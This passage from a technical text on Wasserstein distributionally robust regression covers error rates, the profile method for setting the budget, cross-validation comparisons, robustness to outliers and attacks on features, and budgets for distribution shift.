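for every vector v that is concentrated on some set of s features, in the sense that its absolute entries outside the set add up to at most three times those inside. Two identical columns violate the condition, because v = (1, −1) changes the coefficients without changing any prediction.

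The restricted eigenvalue condition helps because it links errors in the predictions to errors in the coefficients. Let D be the root mean squared difference between the fitted and true predictions. In general, D² is at most of order δ times the size of the coefficient error, which we know only to be bounded. Under the condition, the coefficient error is at most a multiple of D, so D² is at most of order δD, and D is at most of order δ. The bound on D² contains the factor s²/κ², whereas standard lasso bounds grow only linearly in s, so it may be looser than necessary when many features matter. Belloni and colleagues had already obtained the fast rate for the square-root lasso, as had Xie and Huo for adversarial training in 2024.

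Stefansson and colleagues checked both rates in the simulations from the previous section. For the fast rate they used ten independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1, five coefficients equal to 3 and five equal to 0, and noise with σ = 0.5. For the slow rate they used the coefficients (2, −1) and two features so correlated that the restricted eigenvalue condition fails. The errors, averaged over ten runs per sample size, fell at the predicted rates. They measured prediction error at the recorded features, so the simulations test the rates but not the protection against changed features.

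### The profile method

A Wasserstein budget can also be chosen from a confidence statement, most directly by making the uncertainty set large enough to contain the true distribution. Blanchet and colleagues object that the usual bounds then require a budget of order n^(−1/d) for n samples and d features. With ten features, and ignoring constants, 10,000 samples give a budget of 0.40, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 10²⁰ samples.

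They ask for less, because the statistician wants to learn d coefficients and not a whole distribution. It is enough if the set contains some distribution for which β* is the best linear rule. A rule β is best for P when its residual is uncorrelated with every feature, that is, when

E_P[(Y − βᵀX)X] = 0.

Their profile function R_n(β) is the smallest mean squared movement that turns the empirical distribution into one with this property. The smallest adequate budget is therefore √R_n(β*). It varies from sample to sample, and the profile method takes its (1 − α) quantile. (They state the budget as a squared distance, so their δ is the square of the one used here.)

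The simplest case is estimating the mean of a single variable. A guess θ is best for any distribution with mean θ, and the smallest change that gives the sample this mean is to shift every observation by the same amount. The required budget is therefore the distance between θ and the sample mean. When θ is the true mean, this distance is of order 1/√n, however much the shape of the sample differs from that of the true distribution.

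In regression with β* = 0, the adversary has to remove all the observed cross-moments, which takes a budget of ‖m‖ divided by the root mean square of the responses. This is also the budget at which the robust fit becomes zero. For other values of β*, moving the features changes the predictions as well, and the required budget can be larger. Blanchet and colleagues therefore use an upper bound that does not involve β*. For the square-root lasso with standardised features, their formula is

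δ = (π/(π − 2)) · Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d))/√n.

The factor π/(π − 2), about 2.75, comes from the normal distribution, for which the squared mean absolute error is 2/π times the mean squared error. Blanchet and Kang apply the method to groups of features, and for normal errors their formula contains only the square root of this factor, about 1.66. The smaller factor is enough when the number of features is fixed and the sample is large.

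The next table compares several choices for 1,000 samples, 100 independent features equal to 1 or −1, normal noise and 95 per cent confidence:

| Basis for the budget | δ |
|---|---|
| Largest sampling error in a cross-moment, divided by σ | 0.11 |
| Profile method, with the factor 1.66 | 0.18 |
| Twice the sampling error, as the error bounds for p = 2 require | 0.22 |
| Profile method, with the factor 2.75 | 0.30 |
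| Explicit formula behind the slow rate, with K = 2√π | 0.34 |

All five shrink as 1/√n when the number of features is fixed, but the largest is three times the smallest. The theory therefore determines how the penalty should change with the sample size, but only partly determines how strong it should be.

The profile method guarantees that, in large samples, the true coefficients are best for some distribution in the set with probability close to 1 − α or higher. Blanchet and colleagues do not claim that the set contains the true distribution itself. The robust fit is also always best for some distribution in the set, because the minimum and the maximum can be swapped. They also show that the worst-case error of the fit differs by order 1/√n from the lowest error any linear rule can achieve on the true distribution.

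### The formula against cross-validation

Most analysts choose a penalty by cross-validation. They set aside part of the data, fit the rest with many penalty weights, and keep the weight that predicts the held-out part best. Blanchet and Kang compared this with their formula on simulated data. They generated 16 correlated normal variables and used each variable, its square and its cube as a group, which gave 48 features. The response depended on two of the groups. They repeated the experiment 200 times for each sample size and measured the mean squared error on 1,000 new cases:

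| Training samples | Error with the formula | Error with cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.15 | 7.66 |
| 100 | 5.83 | 5.22 |
| 500 | 4.16 | 4.12 |
| 1,000 | 4.11 | 4.11 |

The formula did clearly worse than cross-validation in small samples and about equally well from 500 samples onwards. With 50 samples, its error on the training data was 5.64, against 3.18 for cross-validation, so it shrank the coefficients more than good prediction required. A budget that covers the true coefficients with high confidence has to allow for unlucky samples, whereas cross-validation is tuned for the best prediction from the sample at hand. The formula is faster because it needs no search over penalty weights.

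Blanchet and Kang also report errors above 70 on new cases for ordinary least squares at every sample size, but these figures are hard to believe. The training errors imply a noise variance of about 4. With 1,000 samples and 48 features, least squares should then have an error only slightly above 4, but the reported error is 72.

For logistic regression, the gap in small samples mattered more. With 50 samples, the average loss on new cases was 0.702 for the formula and 0.628 for cross-validation. The formula did slightly worse than giving both classes equal probability every time, which has a loss of 0.693. With 1,000 samples, both methods had a loss of 0.488. On breast cancer data with 112 training cases and 90 features in 30 groups, the loss was 0.240 for the formula, 0.213 for cross-validation and 15.3 for logistic regression without a penalty.

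### Outliers and deliberate attacks

Chen and Paschalidis used corrupted data to test their method, which combines the absolute error with a group lasso penalty. Their simulations had 100 training samples and 16 features in four groups, two of which affected the response, and they raised 20 or 30 per cent of the responses by five standard deviations of the noise. They compared the method with the lasso, the elastic net, the group lasso and the square-root group lasso. With 30 per cent outliers, its median absolute error was 14.7 per cent lower than the best competitor's at the noise level where its advantage was largest. They attribute the gain over the group lasso on noisy data to the absolute error, so the gain is little evidence about the penalty's value.

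Chen and Paschalidis also tested the method on more than two million surgical records, to predict how long patients stay in hospital. The median absolute error was 0.16, against 0.17 for each of the other methods, an improvement of 7.3 per cent. They suggest that this could mean one or two days for long stays. But they excluded stays of more than 30 days, so the standard deviation of the stays is at most 15 days. Because they divided all variables by their standard deviations, the improvement is less than five hours. In a second task, predicting readmission, all methods had an accuracy of about 0.62. The grouped penalty dropped 16 of the 67 groups, compared with 6 for the ordinary ℓ1 penalty.

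A theorem in their paper could be used to set the budget. If a fraction q of the data comes from an outlying distribution, the Wasserstein distance (with p = 1) between the mixture and the true distribution is q times the distance between the true and outlying distributions. When q is below one half, a budget can therefore include the true distribution but exclude the outlying one. Such a budget does not shrink as the sample grows.

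In Chen and Paschalidis's simulations, however, a budget chosen to include the true distribution would be far too large. If changes to the response count as much as changes to the features, 30 per cent of outliers at a distance of 5σ require a budget of 1.5σ. In the simulations σ is at least 1.1, so the budget would be at least 1.65, and any budget above about 1 sets every coefficient to zero. An uncertainty set of that size also contains many other distributions against which the only safe rule is to ignore the features. Chen and Paschalidis instead chose the penalty using held-out data.

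In the experiments described earlier, the relaxed ridge of Li and colleagues and the adversarial training of Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues both predicted better than standard fits when attacks on the test features were strong enough. These results show that a fit withstands the kind of attack its penalty corresponds to, but not how often real changes resemble that attack.

None of these experiments uses a naturally occurring shift, such as a change in patients or equipment from one year to the next. The surgical records cover 2011 to 2014, so fitting the earlier years and predicting the last would have been a natural test, but Chen and Paschalidis do not report one.

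### Shifts that do not shrink with the sample

Sampling error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, and so does a budget set to cover it. With 100 features and the factor of 2 in the table above, δ is 0.22 for 1,000 samples, 0.022 for 100,000 and 0.0022 for ten million, where the fit is practically least squares. Suppose the instruments that record the features will drift by up to 0.2 after the analyst has fitted the rule. More data does not reduce this drift, so with ten million samples the penalty hardly protects against it.

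Protection against drift needs a budget that stays fixed as n grows, and this has a price. Take a single feature with mean square one, a true slope of 1, noise of variance 1 and unlimited data. Least squares finds the slope 1. The square-root lasso with a fixed δ of 0.3 gives a slope of 0.69. Their mean squared errors on future cases depend on what changes:

| Future cases | Least squares | Fixed budget of 0.3 |
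|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Independent noise of variance 0.09 in the feature | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| True slope falls to 0.7 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Worst movement of the feature within the budget | 1.69 | 1.57 |

The fixed budget helps if the relationship weakens or the feature moves in the most damaging way. It does harm if nothing changes and, in this case, also if the feature only becomes noisier. So an analyst needs to know something about the kind of shift as well as its size.

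One way to allow for both sampling error and shift is to add two budgets. An earlier section showed that, for linear rules and squared error, a Wasserstein set with p = 2 gives the same worst case as a set of means and covariance matrices. Let δ₁ cover the distance between the sample's moments and the true ones, and δ₂ the distance between the true moments and those of future cases. By the triangle inequality, a budget of δ₁ + δ₂ covers the future cases. With a fixed number of features and well-behaved moments, δ₁ falls as 1/√n, so the total approaches δ₂. The analyst cannot estimate δ₂ from the sample, which contains no cases from after the shift, and has to use other sources, such as instrument specifications or changes between past years.

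Cross-validation does not fill this gap, because the held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases. In Blanchet and Kang's simulation, the features were recorded without error, but with 50 samples cross-validation still chose a substantial penalty, because shrinking the coefficients reduced the effect of noise in the responses. The size of that penalty therefore did not measure errors in the features. With a very large sample, cross-validation may choose almost no penalty even if the instruments are about to drift.

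The analyst can still work out which budget a cross-validated penalty corresponds to. If cross-validation selects a lasso weight of 0.2 and the root mean squared residual is 2, the fit is also the square-root lasso with δ = 0.2/(2 × 2) = 0.05. It therefore has the smallest worst-case error of any linear rule when features can move by up to 0.05 in root mean square. If the instruments' specifications allow errors of 0.2, the penalty is too weak to guard against the worst of them. If the analyst holds out a later year or another site instead of a random part of the data, the selected penalty can reflect real shifts, but only ones like those that have already occurred.
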